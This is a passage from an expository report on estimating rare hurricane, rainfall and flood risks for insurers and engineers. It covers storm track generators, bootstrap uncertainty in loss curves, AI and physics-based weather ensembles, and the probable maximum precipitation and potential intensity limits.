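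Two models from 2026 use machine learning for parts of the task. In *PepC-Global*, Gao and Lin (2026) tuned the model separately for each ocean basin, since storms form and turn differently in each, and made storm decay over land depend on environmental conditions. In their own tests on data left out of the fitting, each part of the model did better than the usual linear equations.

In *Learning a Stochastic Differential Equation Model of Tropical Cyclone Intensification*, Gee and Ravela (2026) started with 56 candidate terms for an intensity equation and used an algorithm to choose ten. They then simulated 100 versions of each recorded storm from 1979 to 2015 and treated the result as 3,600 years. The simulated intensities vary, but the tracks are the same 36 years' tracks repeated 100 times. Their results were competitive with those of a leading physical model.

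Gee and Ravela also describe the weaknesses of the older approaches. Regressions match past storms closely but can fail where data are sparse. Physical models should work better in unfamiliar conditions, but they can underestimate the most extreme intensities. Weather models that simulate whole storms, the subject of the next section, avoid some of these simplifications but need much more computing power.

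### What storms that missed can add

Suppose 30 storms have passed off a stretch of coast in 50 years, and on average 5% of storms there turn and strike it (made-up figures). The expected number of strikes is 1.5, or one every 33 years. An analyst who counts only strikes might well find none or three, since the standard error of such a count is about 80%. The count of offshore storms has a standard error of only 18%. The 5% is also uncertain, but the analyst can estimate that rate from how storms turn throughout the surrounding sea. A basin-wide generator does this calculation for every coast at once.

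Simulated storms provide more data, but a generator with faulty tracks can bias estimates everywhere. Hall and Jewson (2006), in *Predicting hurricane regional landfall rates*, tested whether the benefit of the extra data outweighs the bias. They divided the coast from the Yucatán peninsula to Canada into 39 segments and compared two ways of predicting annual hurricane landfalls on each. The local method used only past landfalls on that segment and averaged over all possible Poisson rates, so a segment with no recorded landfalls did not get a probability of zero. The other method counted landfalls in 500 years simulated by their own basin-wide track model.

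The test left out each year from 1950 to 2003 in turn, fitted both methods to the other 53 years, and recorded the probability each method gave to the observed number of hurricanes in the omitted year. A method's score is the average logarithm of these probabilities. Because the fit excludes the year being predicted, extra parameters don't improve the score just by fitting the past more closely.

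The track model scored better on 34 of the 39 segments. If the two methods were equally good and the segments independent, the chance of such a result would be about one in 800,000. Neighbouring segments share storms and model errors, so the evidence is weaker than that, though still strong. Hall and Jewson concluded that one stretch of coast where the two methods differed had probably, by chance, had more hurricanes in those 54 years than should be expected there.

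*Comparison of Local and Basinwide Methods for Risk Assessment*, the published version of the study, found that the track model did better on coastal sections of several hundred kilometres or less, while the local method did better on longer ones, which have more landfalls in their own records. *SST and North American Tropical Cyclone Landfall* (2008) reports that the track model's landfall rate for the whole North American coast was 12% too low, a statistically significant error. On a short section, the track model reduces sampling error by more than enough to offset a bias of that size.

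An insurer with property in one county therefore gains more from a generator than an insurer that covers the entire coast. The test scored only counts of hurricanes of any strength in ordinary years, and 54 years is too short a period to test predictions of 250-year losses. Hall and Jewson also note that their model's better score does not show that other track models would score better too.

### A century of storms behind 10,000 simulated years

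*Uncertainty in Hurricane Risk Modeling and Implications for Securitization* (Miller, 1999) examines the uncertainty that remains in the loss curve. Miller, who worked at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, counted about 210 US hurricane landfalls in the previous 100 years. The count depends on how landfall is defined, and Weinkle et al. report a lower number.

Ideally, he would have drawn 210 storms at random from the record, allowing repeats, built a new catastrophe model from them, and repeated this hundreds of times. The spread of the resulting loss curves would show how much depends on which storms happened to occur. Because building hundreds of models would take too long, he used a shortcut called a parametric bootstrap:

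1. Run a commercial hurricane model for an insurer's portfolio and fit a smooth curve to the losses per hurricane, F in the Poisson formula.
2. Draw 210 random losses from that curve, as if another century had passed.
3. Fit a new curve to those 210 losses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 curves.

He combined the 500 curves with the uncertainty in the hurricane rate λ for three portfolios spread over a large part of the United States. For return periods between 80 and 1,000 years, the 90% interval ran from about 0.5 to 2.5 times the modelled loss. For a modelled 250-year loss of $10 billion, the interval is roughly $5 billion to $25 billion.

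Almost all of this uncertainty comes from F. λ is estimated from the record at 2.07 hurricanes a year, with a standard error of 0.16, or about 8%. An interval based on uncertainty in F alone was nearly identical to the full interval.

Miller checked the size of the interval with a rough calculation. The coast from Mexico to Canada is about 3,100 nautical miles long, and he assumed that only storms passing through a window of about 200 nautical miles could damage a given site. On average, 14 of the 210 storms would have passed through that window. The standard error of a count of 14 is about 3.7, or 27%, which he rounded to 30%. If losses are proportional to the number of storms, the 90% interval is about ±50%.

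That agrees with the lower end of Miller's interval, but his upper end is 2.5 times the modelled loss instead of 1.5. He attributes the extra width to other sources of uncertainty. One is surely the size of the worst losses, which a count of storms does not measure.

The interval could be too wide for some models, because the bootstrap assumes that a catastrophe model contains only as much information as 210 random losses. A basin-wide generator also uses physical limits on intensity and storms that missed the coast, though Hall and Jewson's results suggest that those storms probably add little for portfolios along the whole coast. But the interval leaves out errors in the vulnerability curves, in the choice of model and in the assumption of a stationary climate. Miller therefore called his estimate of the uncertainty a lower bound, which seems right for a model that relies mainly on landfalls.

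Miller also compared the error from the short historical record with the error from simulation for a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose money if a disaster costs the insurer more than a set amount. USAA, a US insurer, had arranged the bond to cover part of its hurricane losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. The model gave a 1.35% annual probability of a loss above $1 billion. Miller assumed that the model simulated 10,000 years, in which case 135 of them had such a loss, and the standard error of that count is 8.5%.

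The table shows how far the expected loss to investors at the 99th percentile lies above the best estimate. The rows for 2,500 and 40,000 years and for 400 years of storms use the rule that quadrupling the data halves the error.

| Source of error | 99th percentile above best estimate |
|---|---|
| 2,500 simulated years | 50% |
| 10,000 simulated years | 25% |
| 40,000 simulated years | 12.5% |
| 100 years of recorded storms | 190% to 230% |
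| 400 years of recorded storms | 95% to 115% |

The figures for recorded storms come from Miller's three portfolios, with the layers set to the same probabilities as USAA's. If the two kinds of error are independent, going from 10,000 to 40,000 simulated years reduces the combined error by less than 1%. Halving the record error would require reliable records going back to the 1620s. Miller also cites James Moore, who resampled insurers' loss records for 1956 to 1994 instead of using a hurricane model. Moore's figures for similar contracts were 125% to 183%, so the large record error doesn't come only from Miller's bootstrap setup.

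### Four generators, one storm record

Modellers can get very different losses from much the same observations. *Intercomparison of regional loss estimates from global synthetic tropical cyclone models* (Meiler, Vogt and colleagues, 2022) compares losses from four storm generators, using the same wind, property and damage calculations for each so that differences in the results come from the storms. Three of the generators are STORM, the MIT method and CHAZ, and the fourth makes 99 randomly shifted copies of each recorded track.

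In the North Indian Ocean, the estimated 100-year damage was $40 billion with the shifted copies, $106 billion with the MIT method, $109 billion with CHAZ and $246 billion with STORM. In the North Atlantic and Eastern Pacific together, the four estimates ranged from $169 billion to $359 billion.

The figure for the North Indian Ocean is low because the shifted copies do not vary a storm's strength along its new path, which makes them too weak overall. STORM, by contrast, produces too many intense landfalls there, especially in the Bay of Bengal. About 3% of its storms in that ocean cause more than $100 billion of damage, compared with 0.3% to 0.4% for the MIT method and CHAZ. STORM had only about 75 storms from which to estimate tracks, pressure changes and the intensity cap for the whole basin, and Meiler and colleagues advise against using it there. The MIT method and CHAZ are less affected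 by the lack of storms because they also use global data on the atmosphere and ocean.

The generators' range in the North Atlantic and Eastern Pacific spans a factor of about two, less than the factor of five between the ends of Miller's interval. Even close agreement between generators would not show that the error from the short record is small, because all four use observations from about 1980 to 2018, and a run of unusually quiet or busy decades would affect them in similar ways. The MIT method depends least on the storm record, but its number of storms is still adjusted to match the observed number.

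Meiler and colleagues also give 90% intervals for each generator. For the 100-year damage, the width is generally 30% to 60% of the median estimate. They calculated these intervals by resampling the simulated storms, so the intervals measure mainly simulation error and greatly understate the full uncertainty.

Past losses can rule out some of the results. Average annual damage in the North Atlantic and Eastern Pacific ranged from about $26 billion to $82 billion across the datasets, while Weinkle et al. put the average normalized damage from US hurricanes at $16.7 billion a year. The region also includes Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, but they are unlikely to explain the gap between $16.7 billion and $82 billion. Meiler and colleagues suspect that CHAZ, which gave high averages, overestimates the damage from frequent storms. Past losses can't settle the 100-year figure, which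 ranged from $169 billion to $359 billion. US damage has exceeded $200 billion in one year out of 118, which is compatible with both ends of that range.

### Simulated winds and fitted curves

A long simulation lets an analyst read return periods directly from the ranked results, without fitting a distribution. *Estimation of global tropical cyclone wind speed probabilities using the STORM dataset* (Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, 2020) does this for winds within 100 km of 18 coastal cities. Category 5 winds occurred on average once every 155 years near Miami and once every 1,230 years near Houston. The Houston figure rests on about eight storms in 10,000 simulated years, so its simulation error alone is about 35%.

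Other generators produce different estimates for some cities, and the differences can grow with the strength of the storm. For a Category 1 storm within 150 km of Mumbai, STORM's return period is 66 years, compared with 49 to 97 years in an earlier study by Sobel and colleagues. For a Category 3 storm, it is 138 years, compared with about 500 in the earlier study. Sobel and colleagues thought their figures might understate the danger.

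Design choices can also distort the results for a single city. At Darwin, in northern Australia, STORM's wind speed for a given return period was 38% below another model's. Storms from two basins hit the city, but STORM cuts off each storm at the basin boundary.

The same team tested how the extreme value methods described earlier perform with only 38 years of data. They drew 1,000 random 38-year records from STORM's 10,000 years, fitted five distributions to them, and compared the results with the full simulation. Four of the five gave substantially higher winds, particularly beyond the 100-year level. The gap was largest for the GEV in the North Atlantic, where its 1,000-year wind was 117 m/s above the simulated one. Category 5 begins at about 62 m/s on the same scale, so the fitted wind is physically absurd. The Pareto distribution came closest to the simulation.

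Unlike the simulated winds, most of the fitted curves do not level off near the intensity cap. With only 38 years of data, some samples probably produce a GEV fit with a positive shape parameter ξ and very high wind estimates.

This result can be consistent with the earlier finding by Jewson and colleagues that values exceed best-fit levels too often. A few records with heavy fitted tails can pull the average fitted wind far above the true value, while other records give levels that are too low.

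The simulated tail levels off partly because the modellers built in a cap, so the comparison does not show that the tail is right. In *Tropical cyclone return periods on the U.S. Atlantic coast*, Hall and Kleinn (2010) made a similar comparison with real storms, fitting generalized Pareto distributions to US landfalls from 1950 to 2008 and checking the return periods against those from a basin-wide storm model. The two sets of return periods agreed broadly but differed in detail. Like Hall and Jewson, they saw a trade-off, because the storm model uses more data but has a greater risk of bias.

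A limit on wind speed does not limit losses to the same extent, because losses also depend on the storm's width and, as in KCC's estimates for New York, on where it comes ashore. A generator that produces realistic tracks includes the place of landfall, which a curve fitted to wind speeds leaves out.

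## Weather models and generative AI as a source of extra history

Track generators are fitted to past storms, so they inherit the record error of a short history. Physics-based weather models, which calculate how air, heat and moisture move over time, are another source of storms. Forecasting centres have already run them many thousands of times over recent decades. After a couple of weeks, each run drifts away from the weather that happened, so a forecast made months ahead describes a season that could have happened instead.

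### Old forecasts as alternative winters

In January 2014, 205 mm of rain fell on south-east England, 30% more than in any January for over a century. Flooding that winter led to 18,700 insurance claims across the UK, costing about £451 million. Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017), in *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, asked whether insurers and planners could have seen such a month coming. Their method, UNSEEN (UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles), has four steps:

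1. Start a climate model from the observed state of the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. The Met Office, the UK's weather service, had done this for each May and November over 35 years.
2. Run the model 40 times from each start, with slight differences between runs, for 11 or 16 months.
3. Collect the simulated rainfall of every month from October to March. This gave 22,400 months, compared with 210 observed ones.
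4. Check that the simulated months resemble the observed ones, then count how many exceed the amount of interest.

The simulations gave a 7% chance that at least one month in any given winter would break its rainfall record in south-east England. Records are broken often when the data cover few years. In a steady climate, next January has a 1 in 36 chance of being wetter than the previous 35, and the chance that at least one of six winter months sets a record is about 16%. The region's records were therefore fairly hard to beat for their length.

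In Thompson and colleagues' simulations, the 100-year monthly rainfall total is 205 to 210 mm, which makes January 2014 roughly a 100-year month. When they took 35-year samples from the simulations, the 100-year estimate reached as much as 234 mm, a total that only two months in the full set exceeded. The full set's 22,400 months amount to about 3,700 winters. About 15 of those winters should exceed the 250-year level, though chance would move that count by about a quarter. The team considered simple counting unreliable for events rarer than about once in 1,000 years.

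The 3,700 simulated winters are less varied than 3,700 real ones would be, because all the runs begin from the ocean conditions of the same 35 years and the ocean changes slowly. If those years lacked a pattern of sea temperatures that brings very wet winters, the simulations may lack it too. Thompson and colleagues also used a single climate model and warned that this could make their results overconfident.

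### Independence, stability and fidelity

Thompson and colleagues mainly tested whether the simulated rainfall matched observations. Kelder, Müller and colleagues (2020) set out three checks in *Using UNSEEN trends to detect decadal changes in 100-year precipitation extremes*. They studied the wettest three days of each autumn in western Norway and on the Arctic islands of Svalbard, using seasonal forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that gave them 100 versions of each autumn from 1981 to 2015.

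To check that the runs were independent, Kelder and colleagues correlated the 35 yearly maxima for each pair of runs. The 25 runs for each starting month give 300 pairs, and the typical correlation was close to zero. *Recent European marine heatwaves are unprecedented but not unexpected* explains that correlated runs shrink the effective sample. *Potential for surprising heat and drought events in wheat-producing regions* describes a study that discarded a set of runs only if the median correlation exceeded 0.25. That seems lenient, because by the formula in the section on pooling, 25 runs with an average correlation of 0.25 carry about as much information as four independent ones.

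The stability check tests for drift, in which a model started from real weather gradually moves towards its own slightly different climate. Forecasts for October made in May might then be wetter than those made in August. Kelder and colleagues compared the distributions for the four starting months and found them nearly identical.

The fidelity check compares the observed record with thousands of samples of the same length drawn from the simulations. The model passes if the observed mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of the weight in the tails) each fall within the middle 95% of the sample values. In the British study the model passed in four of six regions of England and Wales. It failed in the two western ones, probably because its 60 km grid cannot represent how hills increase rainfall. The chance of a new monthly rainfall record in at least one of the four regions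 where the model passed was 34% a winter.

This check has little power to detect errors in the tail, where insurers need it most. Even for normally distributed data, the skewness of 35 values has a standard error of about 0.4, so a model with a clearly wrong tail can pass. A model that is wrong on average is easier to catch. In western Norway, the observed extremes were 1.74 times as large as the simulated ones, and the model failed the check.

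The larger sample also lets researchers test whether the probability of extremes has changed over a few decades. For Svalbard, Kelder and colleagues estimated that the three-day rainfall total with a 100-year return period in 1981 had a return period of about 40 years by 2015. They found no significant trend in western Norway.

### Models trained on past weather

Physics-based models are slow, which limits the number of runs. AI weather models are neural networks trained on decades of past weather data, in most cases ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, to predict the next state of the global atmosphere, typically six hours ahead. Once trained, they run orders of magnitude faster than physics-based models.

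Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, used this speed to make 7,424 forecasts for every day of summer 2023, each 15 days long. They combined 29 separately trained copies of one model with 256 slightly different starting states. If forecasts are normally distributed, it takes about 7,000 of them before one is likely to lie four standard deviations from the average. The work took 256 graphics processors three days. According to *Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024), the AI system's index of extreme weather was similar to that of ECMWF's physics-based system.

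The forecasts total about 28,000 years of weather, but they all start from days in the summer of 2023. They can therefore show how much hotter that summer might have been, but not how often such a summer occurs.

To estimate return periods, a model has to run freely for many years. Gao (2026), in *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence*, proposes a framework, TAISE, that does this with FourCastNet, an existing AI weather model. The model forecasts ten days, then starts again from the tenth day. In a trial, 1,825 repetitions produced 50 years of daily global weather in 65 hours on one processor, for about $130. A detection program found 2,157 cyclones around North America. Gao estimates that 10,000 years would cost about $26,000 on the same hardware, compared with at least $5 million for a conventional event set.

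The comparison leaves out much of the work. Gao reports that the simulated cyclones were too weak and proposes two further stages, not yet tested, to sharpen the storms and match their strength to historical records. The matching would use extreme value theory and past observations, so estimates of the most extreme storms would again depend on the short record. Gao also suggests restarting the model from real weather about every five years to stop errors from building up. The trial did not compare the frequency of strong storms with historical records in detail.

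Insurers are interested in the approach. In January 2026, the flood modelling company Fathom announced that it and its owner, Swiss Re, were building 50,000-year flood event sets with "AI-enhanced climate models" to capture more extreme outcomes and remove historical biases (Fathom, 2026). Such a set should contain about 200 years with losses above the 250-year level, enough to make simulation error small. The accuracy of that level also depends on how well the climate models simulate extremes, and Fathom did not explain how it would check this.

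### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model can produce storms stronger than any in its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event that is absent from the record. The team simulated this absence by leaving storms out of the training data.

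They trained FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 in five ways, each with five different random starting values, for a total of 25 models. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central pressure. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. They tested the models on the 20 storms whose pressure fell below 970 hPa between 2018 and 2023, forecasting each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

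| Data removed before training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| None | Storms intensified, though not quite enough |
| A random 25%, keeping all strong tropical cyclones | About the same as with all the data |
| Every moment with a tropical cyclone below 988 hPa (25%) | Intensification stalled near 980 hPa |
| Such moments in the western Pacific only | Many western Pacific storms fell well below 970 hPa |
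| Such moments in the North Atlantic only | Many North Atlantic storms fell well below 970 hPa |

The models trained without any strong tropical cyclones never forecast pressures as low as the lowest observed. When a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the storm strengthened for about a day and then stalled near the maximum intensity in the training data. When a forecast began with the storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models weakened it. A few forecasts fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The random removal shows that the smaller training set did not cause these failures.

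Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the same models did as well as the others on global weather, the tracks of strong cyclones and the intensity of weak ones. An insurer using such a model to generate storms would get realistic weather and tracks, but the costliest storms would be missing.

Models trained without any strong western Pacific cyclones could still forecast one there if their training data included strong cyclones from other oceans. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as the model trained on all the data. This works like pooling, since a storm unprecedented on one coast may already have happened on another. Mid-latitude winter storms did not help, although their central pressures can be just as low. They draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas hurricanes get theirs from the heat released when water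 vapour condenses.

Sun and colleagues also checked a physical law. Above the lowest layer of air, the pull of the low pressure at a cyclone's centre nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air:

g × dZ/dr = V²/r + fV.

Here Z is the height of a surface of equal pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed around it, g gravity, and f a term for the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance, but those forecast by FourCastNet did not within about 200 km of the centre, even when the model had trained on all the data. That version still forecast strong storms fairly well, so the missing balance is probably not why the other version failed.

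The team tested one model and one kind of weather, but they expect the result to apply to other AI weather models that learn in the same way. They warn that such models may not reduce the sampling error in the return periods of storms beyond the training data. Reducing that error is the main reason for wanting long simulations.

Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three of them on 178 tropical cyclones and finds improvements over ECMWF's physics-based system, but the operational models' storm intensities stayed close to those in ERA5 even after further training on other data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model that also learned from a dedicated cyclone database and predicted intensity better than a specialised hurricane model. Better data can fix much of the weakness in predicting intensity for storms like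 those on record. But skill at forecasting real storms a few days ahead does not show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in its database.

### StormGen and short rainfall records

A study of rainfall had a more hopeful result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained a generator called StormGen on 268 storms from ten years of hourly rainfall over south-east Texas. Given the first six hours of a real storm and a desired duration and intensity, StormGen produces rainfall maps for all the remaining hours at once. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic picture step by step, as many image generators do.

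The team counted how many of the most severe 2% of storms had a close match among the generated ones. StormGen matched 45%, an equally large catalogue of real storms matched 33%, and a common method that moves recorded storms to new places matched 3%. The difference between StormGen and the real catalogue is within the margin of error. With 389 storms in the ten-year archive, a storm in the top 2% comes about every 15 months, so the test covers storms far more common than a 1-in-250-year event.

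Tsao and colleagues also withheld 96 of the most extreme storm sequences, including Hurricane Harvey, from StormGen's training data, then used the model to continue each storm from its first hours. For a typical withheld storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak rainfall. The test differs from FourCastNet's in ways that may explain why StormGen's result looks better. The withheld storms had extreme combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may still have included some storms as long and others as intense. The team also set StormGen to produce extreme storms.

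StormGen's storms tend to be too long and too wet. Starting from one hour of Harvey's rain, it gave a median of 268 mm over the next 24 hours for two Houston watersheds, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues therefore treat its storms as scenarios for testing flood defences and say their frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods. Such scenarios are useful because flooding depends on the timing and location of rain as well as the total. When the team scaled 39 recorded storms to the same 24-hour rainfall, the middle 80% of simulated peak river flows still ranged from about 4,100 to 10,100 m³/s.

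Some of the paper's evidence for StormGen needs careful reading. The introduction reports that adding generated storms to a catalogue of 12 raised the share of later flood responses the catalogue covered from 60% to 76%. The results section reports a rise from 72% to 97%, but the storms added there are altered versions of recorded storms, used in place of StormGen's output.

### Physical laws, training samples and bias correction

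A physics-based model applies the same equations to a record storm as to an ordinary one, which gives some reason to trust its simulations of storms stronger than any observed. It can still be wrong, because its grid is coarse and it represents showers and clouds with approximate formulas. There is little reason to trust an AI model's simulations of such storms unless similar ones occurred somewhere in its training data. Sun and colleagues see promise in using a fast AI model to pick out the simulations heading towards an extreme and a physics-based model to calculate what happens.

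Both kinds of model need bias correction, but the historical record can be used to estimate the correction only for fairly common events. Kelder and colleagues multiplied all their simulated extremes for western Norway by 1.74. The factor was almost the same whether they based it on the mean, the median or the 20-year level, which supports it within the range of the record. Applying it to rarer events is extrapolation. Much of the factor makes up for convective rain (showers and thunderstorms), which the team left out of the simulated totals because the model's grid is too coarse to resolve it. Their figures imply that such rain adds about 40% to the large-scale rain in a typical extreme. If it added only 20% in a 250-year event, the corrected 250-year rainfall would be about 17% too high.

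The correction can miss an AI model's error completely. FourCastNet forecast weak cyclones about equally well whether or not it had trained on strong ones, so a correction estimated from weak cyclones would have been about the same for both versions, even though only the version trained on strong cyclones could produce a Category 5 storm.

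## Physical upper limits: probable maximum precipitation and maximum storm intensity

Engineers who build large dams must extrapolate further than insurers, because a dam above a town has to survive storms much rarer than once in 250 years. Since the 1940s, US engineers have estimated the most rain that could physically fall on the land draining to the dam, called the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), rather than assign a probability to such storms. Meteorologists have a similar limit for hurricane winds. Insurers could use such limits to exclude physically implausible extremes from a fitted curve or a simulated event set.

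The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Estimation of Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)* (2009) defines PMP as the theoretical maximum precipitation for a given duration, area, place and time of year. Hydrologists convert it into a probable maximum flood, which determines a dam's height and the size of its spillway, the channel that lets excess water past. The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people, and 50 nuclear power plants, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024).

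### Scaling up the greatest storms

The usual method starts from storms that have already happened and has four steps:

1. Collect the greatest storms on record in the region. The method assumes that these turned moisture into rain about as efficiently as any storm can.
2. Scale up each storm's rainfall to the most moisture the air could have held.
3. Move each storm to the site of the dam, if a similar storm could occur there.
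4. For each duration and area, take the largest rainfall that any of the scaled storms produces.

Suppose 300 mm of rain fell in a day while the column of air above the ground held 50 mm of water. (A storm can drop more than the column holds because winds keep bringing in moist air.) If the local maximum for the column is 70 mm, the scaled rainfall is 300 × 70/50, or 420 mm. At a dam farther inland, where the maximum is 60 mm, the same storm scales to 360 mm. In mountains, analysts also multiply by the ratio of the 100-year rainfall at the dam to the 100-year rainfall where the storm occurred.

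The last step, enveloping, combines figures from different storms. A thunderstorm may set the six-hour figure and a slow hurricane the three-day figure, so the two need not come from the same storm.

The short record affects the scaling step too, because the "maximum" moisture usually comes from the highest humidity in about 50 years of measurements. A longer record would probably contain a higher value. The National Academies also found no support in observations or models for the assumption that rainfall rises in proportion to moisture.

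Moving recorded storms to other locations affects the estimates even more. In July 1942, a storm at Smethport, Pennsylvania, dropped 780 mm in four and a half hours. The area had no conventional rain gauges, so surveyors collected more than 400 readings from containers that had caught the rain, and the record figure comes from a mason jar. PMP estimates for much of the eastern United States depend strongly on analysts' judgement of how far from Smethport that storm could have occurred. WMO acknowledges that no method exists for measuring the accuracy of a PMP estimate.

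### Hershfield's formula

For small catchments, engineers can use a statistical formula that D. M. Hershfield published in the United States in 1961:

PMP = mean + K × standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation are those of the site's yearly maximum rainfalls. To find K, Hershfield used about 95,000 station-years of data from 2,645 rain gauges. For each gauge, he subtracted the mean of the other yearly maxima from the largest one and divided by their standard deviation. The highest value was 15, which he used for K. He later let K vary between 5 and 20, depending on the duration of the rain and the site's mean.

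Koutsoyiannis (1999), in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation*, asked whether those data contain any sign of a limit. If rainfall had an upper limit, K should level off as its values get rarer, but on his plot it rose faster and faster. He fitted a GEV with a shape parameter ξ of 0.13, which gives a moderately heavy tail with no upper limit, to all the data and found that K = 15 corresponds to a return period of about 60,000 years. A larger set of gauges would probably have produced a larger K.

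The 60,000-year return period is a rough estimate, because Koutsoyiannis treated gauges in different climates as samples from one distribution. When he let ξ vary between simulated gauges and estimated the means and standard deviations as Hershfield had, the return period was between 28,500 and 53,300 years. As with pooled river gauges, the 95,000 station-years also provide less evidence than 95,000 independent years would, because one storm can reach several gauges.

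Athens has 136 years of daily rainfall data, with an average yearly maximum of 47.9 mm and a standard deviation of 21.7 mm. Hershfield's method sets the PMP at K standard deviations above that average. For Athens, K is about 17 and the PMP is 424 mm, almost three times the highest daily total on record (151 mm). Under a GEV distribution with ξ = 0.16, 424 mm has a return period of 60,000 years. Koutsoyiannis proposed describing the PMP by its return period instead of as a maximum, since this allows for larger amounts.

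### A limit that storms exceed

The hydrologist M. A. Benson made a harsher version of this criticism in 1973. He wrote that engineers should have abandoned the concept of "maximum possible" precipitation when they could not establish such a maximum, but they renamed it "probable maximum" and kept the method. He thought the method survived because it relieved engineers of deciding how much risk to accept.

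Estimated rainfall from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 slightly exceeded the published PMP over large areas. Kao, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and his team compared the storm with the US weather service's PMP values from 1978. In 72 hours, 805 mm fell over 5,000 square miles, against a PMP of 780 mm, and 686 mm fell over 10,000 square miles, against a PMP of 673 mm. Errors in the rainfall estimates could explain these small margins. However, the team did not scale Harvey's rainfall for moisture, as the PMP method does for every other storm. Rainfall at single points stayed within the limit. The Harris County Flood Control District, which covers Houston, put the largest four-day total, 47.4 inches (1,204 mm), at 95% of PMP.

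Kappel and Hultstrand (2020) call PMP a theoretical upper limit but give it an annual probability of about one in a million or less, so in their view such storms can and do occur. Published estimates of its return period range from 10,000 to a billion years. Harvey is some evidence for the shorter return periods. If the United States had 100 regions with independent storms (a made-up number), the 39 years between the publication of the limits and Harvey would amount to 3,900 years of record. The chance of at least one storm above PMP in that record would be 0.4% if its annual probability were one in a million, 6% at one in 60,000 and 32% at one in 10,000.

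The limit may also be rising. *Hurricane Harvey Highlights*, a journal paper on the same rainfall data, reports that yearly maximum moisture has increased significantly since 1949 in the observations it examined.

### The 2024 definition

The National Academies concluded that nobody has made a compelling case, from physics or statistics, that rainfall has an upper limit. They recommended redefining probable maximum precipitation (PMP) as the depth of rain for a given duration, place and area "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded", for a stated climate period.

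The National Academies left the choice of probability to government agencies and dam safety officials. If the probability were 1 in 10,000 a year for each of the 16,000 high-hazard dams, about two a year would face catastrophic failure, which the Academies thought society would probably not accept. At one in a million, it would be about one every 60 years. Few dams have failed because a flood exceeded their design, which suggests that existing dams have on average done much better than 1 in 10,000.

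In the long run, the National Academies want NOAA to simulate rainfall with climate models fine enough to represent individual storms, and to estimate the rare depth from the simulated distribution. This would remove the need for judgements about moving storms to new locations, but it would introduce the model errors covered in the previous section. Brief, local downpours are the hardest to simulate, and they matter for the half of high-hazard dams whose catchments are smaller than 20 square kilometres.

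Progress since then has been slow. In December 2025, NOAA still gave the old definition on its project page, *Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation Modernization*, and promised new values by June 2030 if the work is fully funded. Mahoney (2026), in *Project Updates*, reported in October that the project's library of historical storms had grown to 40 cases and that the first long simulations should finish by the middle of 2027. A working group on the definition was still at the draft stage. Funding from the infrastructure law that paid for the early work ended in September 2026, and one of the project's support teams left then. Meanwhile, many engineering projects still use PMP, according to *Research to Develop Guidance on Extreme Precipitation Frequency Estimates in Orographic Regions* (Holman, Verdin and Keeney, 2026), a report for the US nuclear regulator.

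### The hurricane as a heat engine

The limit on hurricane winds has a stronger basis in physics. Kerry Emanuel of MIT worked out the theory in the 1980s by treating a hurricane as a heat engine. Air spirals in over the warm sea and gains heat, mainly through evaporation. It rises around the eye, loses the heat at the cold top of the storm, and sinks far away. The share of the heat that an ideal engine turns into motion depends only on the temperatures at the sea surface and the top of the storm. Lecture notes from Harvard give typical values of 303 kelvin (30°C) and 200 kelvin, so the share is (303 − 200)/303, or about a third.

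The sea supplies heat roughly in proportion to the wind speed V, while friction with the surface drains energy in proportion to V³, as Emanuel explained in Physics Today. In a weak storm the supply exceeds the loss and the winds can strengthen. At some speed the two are equal, and that speed is the maximum potential intensity:

V² = (C_k / C_D) × (T_s − T_o)/T_o × (k* − k).

T_s and T_o are the temperatures of the sea surface and the storm's top. The last bracket is the difference in heat content per kilogram between air saturated at the sea's temperature and the air above it. C_k and C_D measure how easily heat and momentum pass between sea and air. The temperature fraction has T_o as its denominator, rather than T_s, because friction warms the air and the storm reuses that heat. With illustrative values of 1 for C_k/C_D and 14,000 joules per kilogram for the difference in heat content,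 V is about 85 m/s (190 mph).

The inputs are uncertain. Emanuel (1991) described the rate of heat transfer from the sea as highly controversial. If C_k/C_D were 0.7 instead of 1, the limit in the example would be 159 mph. *The Control of Environmental Stratification* finds in idealised simulations that how temperature changes with height in the surrounding air also matters more than researchers had thought.

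A few storms have come close to their limits. Hurricane Melissa's winds reached 190 mph in October 2025, just before it struck Jamaica, against an estimated limit of 197 to 200 mph (Masters, *How strong can a hurricane get in a warming world?*, 2026). Hurricane Irma had winds of 175 mph in 2017, when its limit was 180 mph. Most hurricanes fall well short, partly because the formula leaves out wind shear and the effect of slow storm movement.

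A storm can exceed the maximum wind speed estimated for a particular city. Masters puts this limit at about 226 mph for Miami and 112 mph for New York, after raising Emanuel's older figures by 9 mph for recent warming. The 1938 hurricane struck New York State with winds of 121 mph. A fast storm from the south can arrive before it has weakened to the intensity the local water can sustain, so an analyst who capped New York's winds at the local limit would exclude winds as strong as those of 1938.

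### What a limit adds to a 250-year estimate
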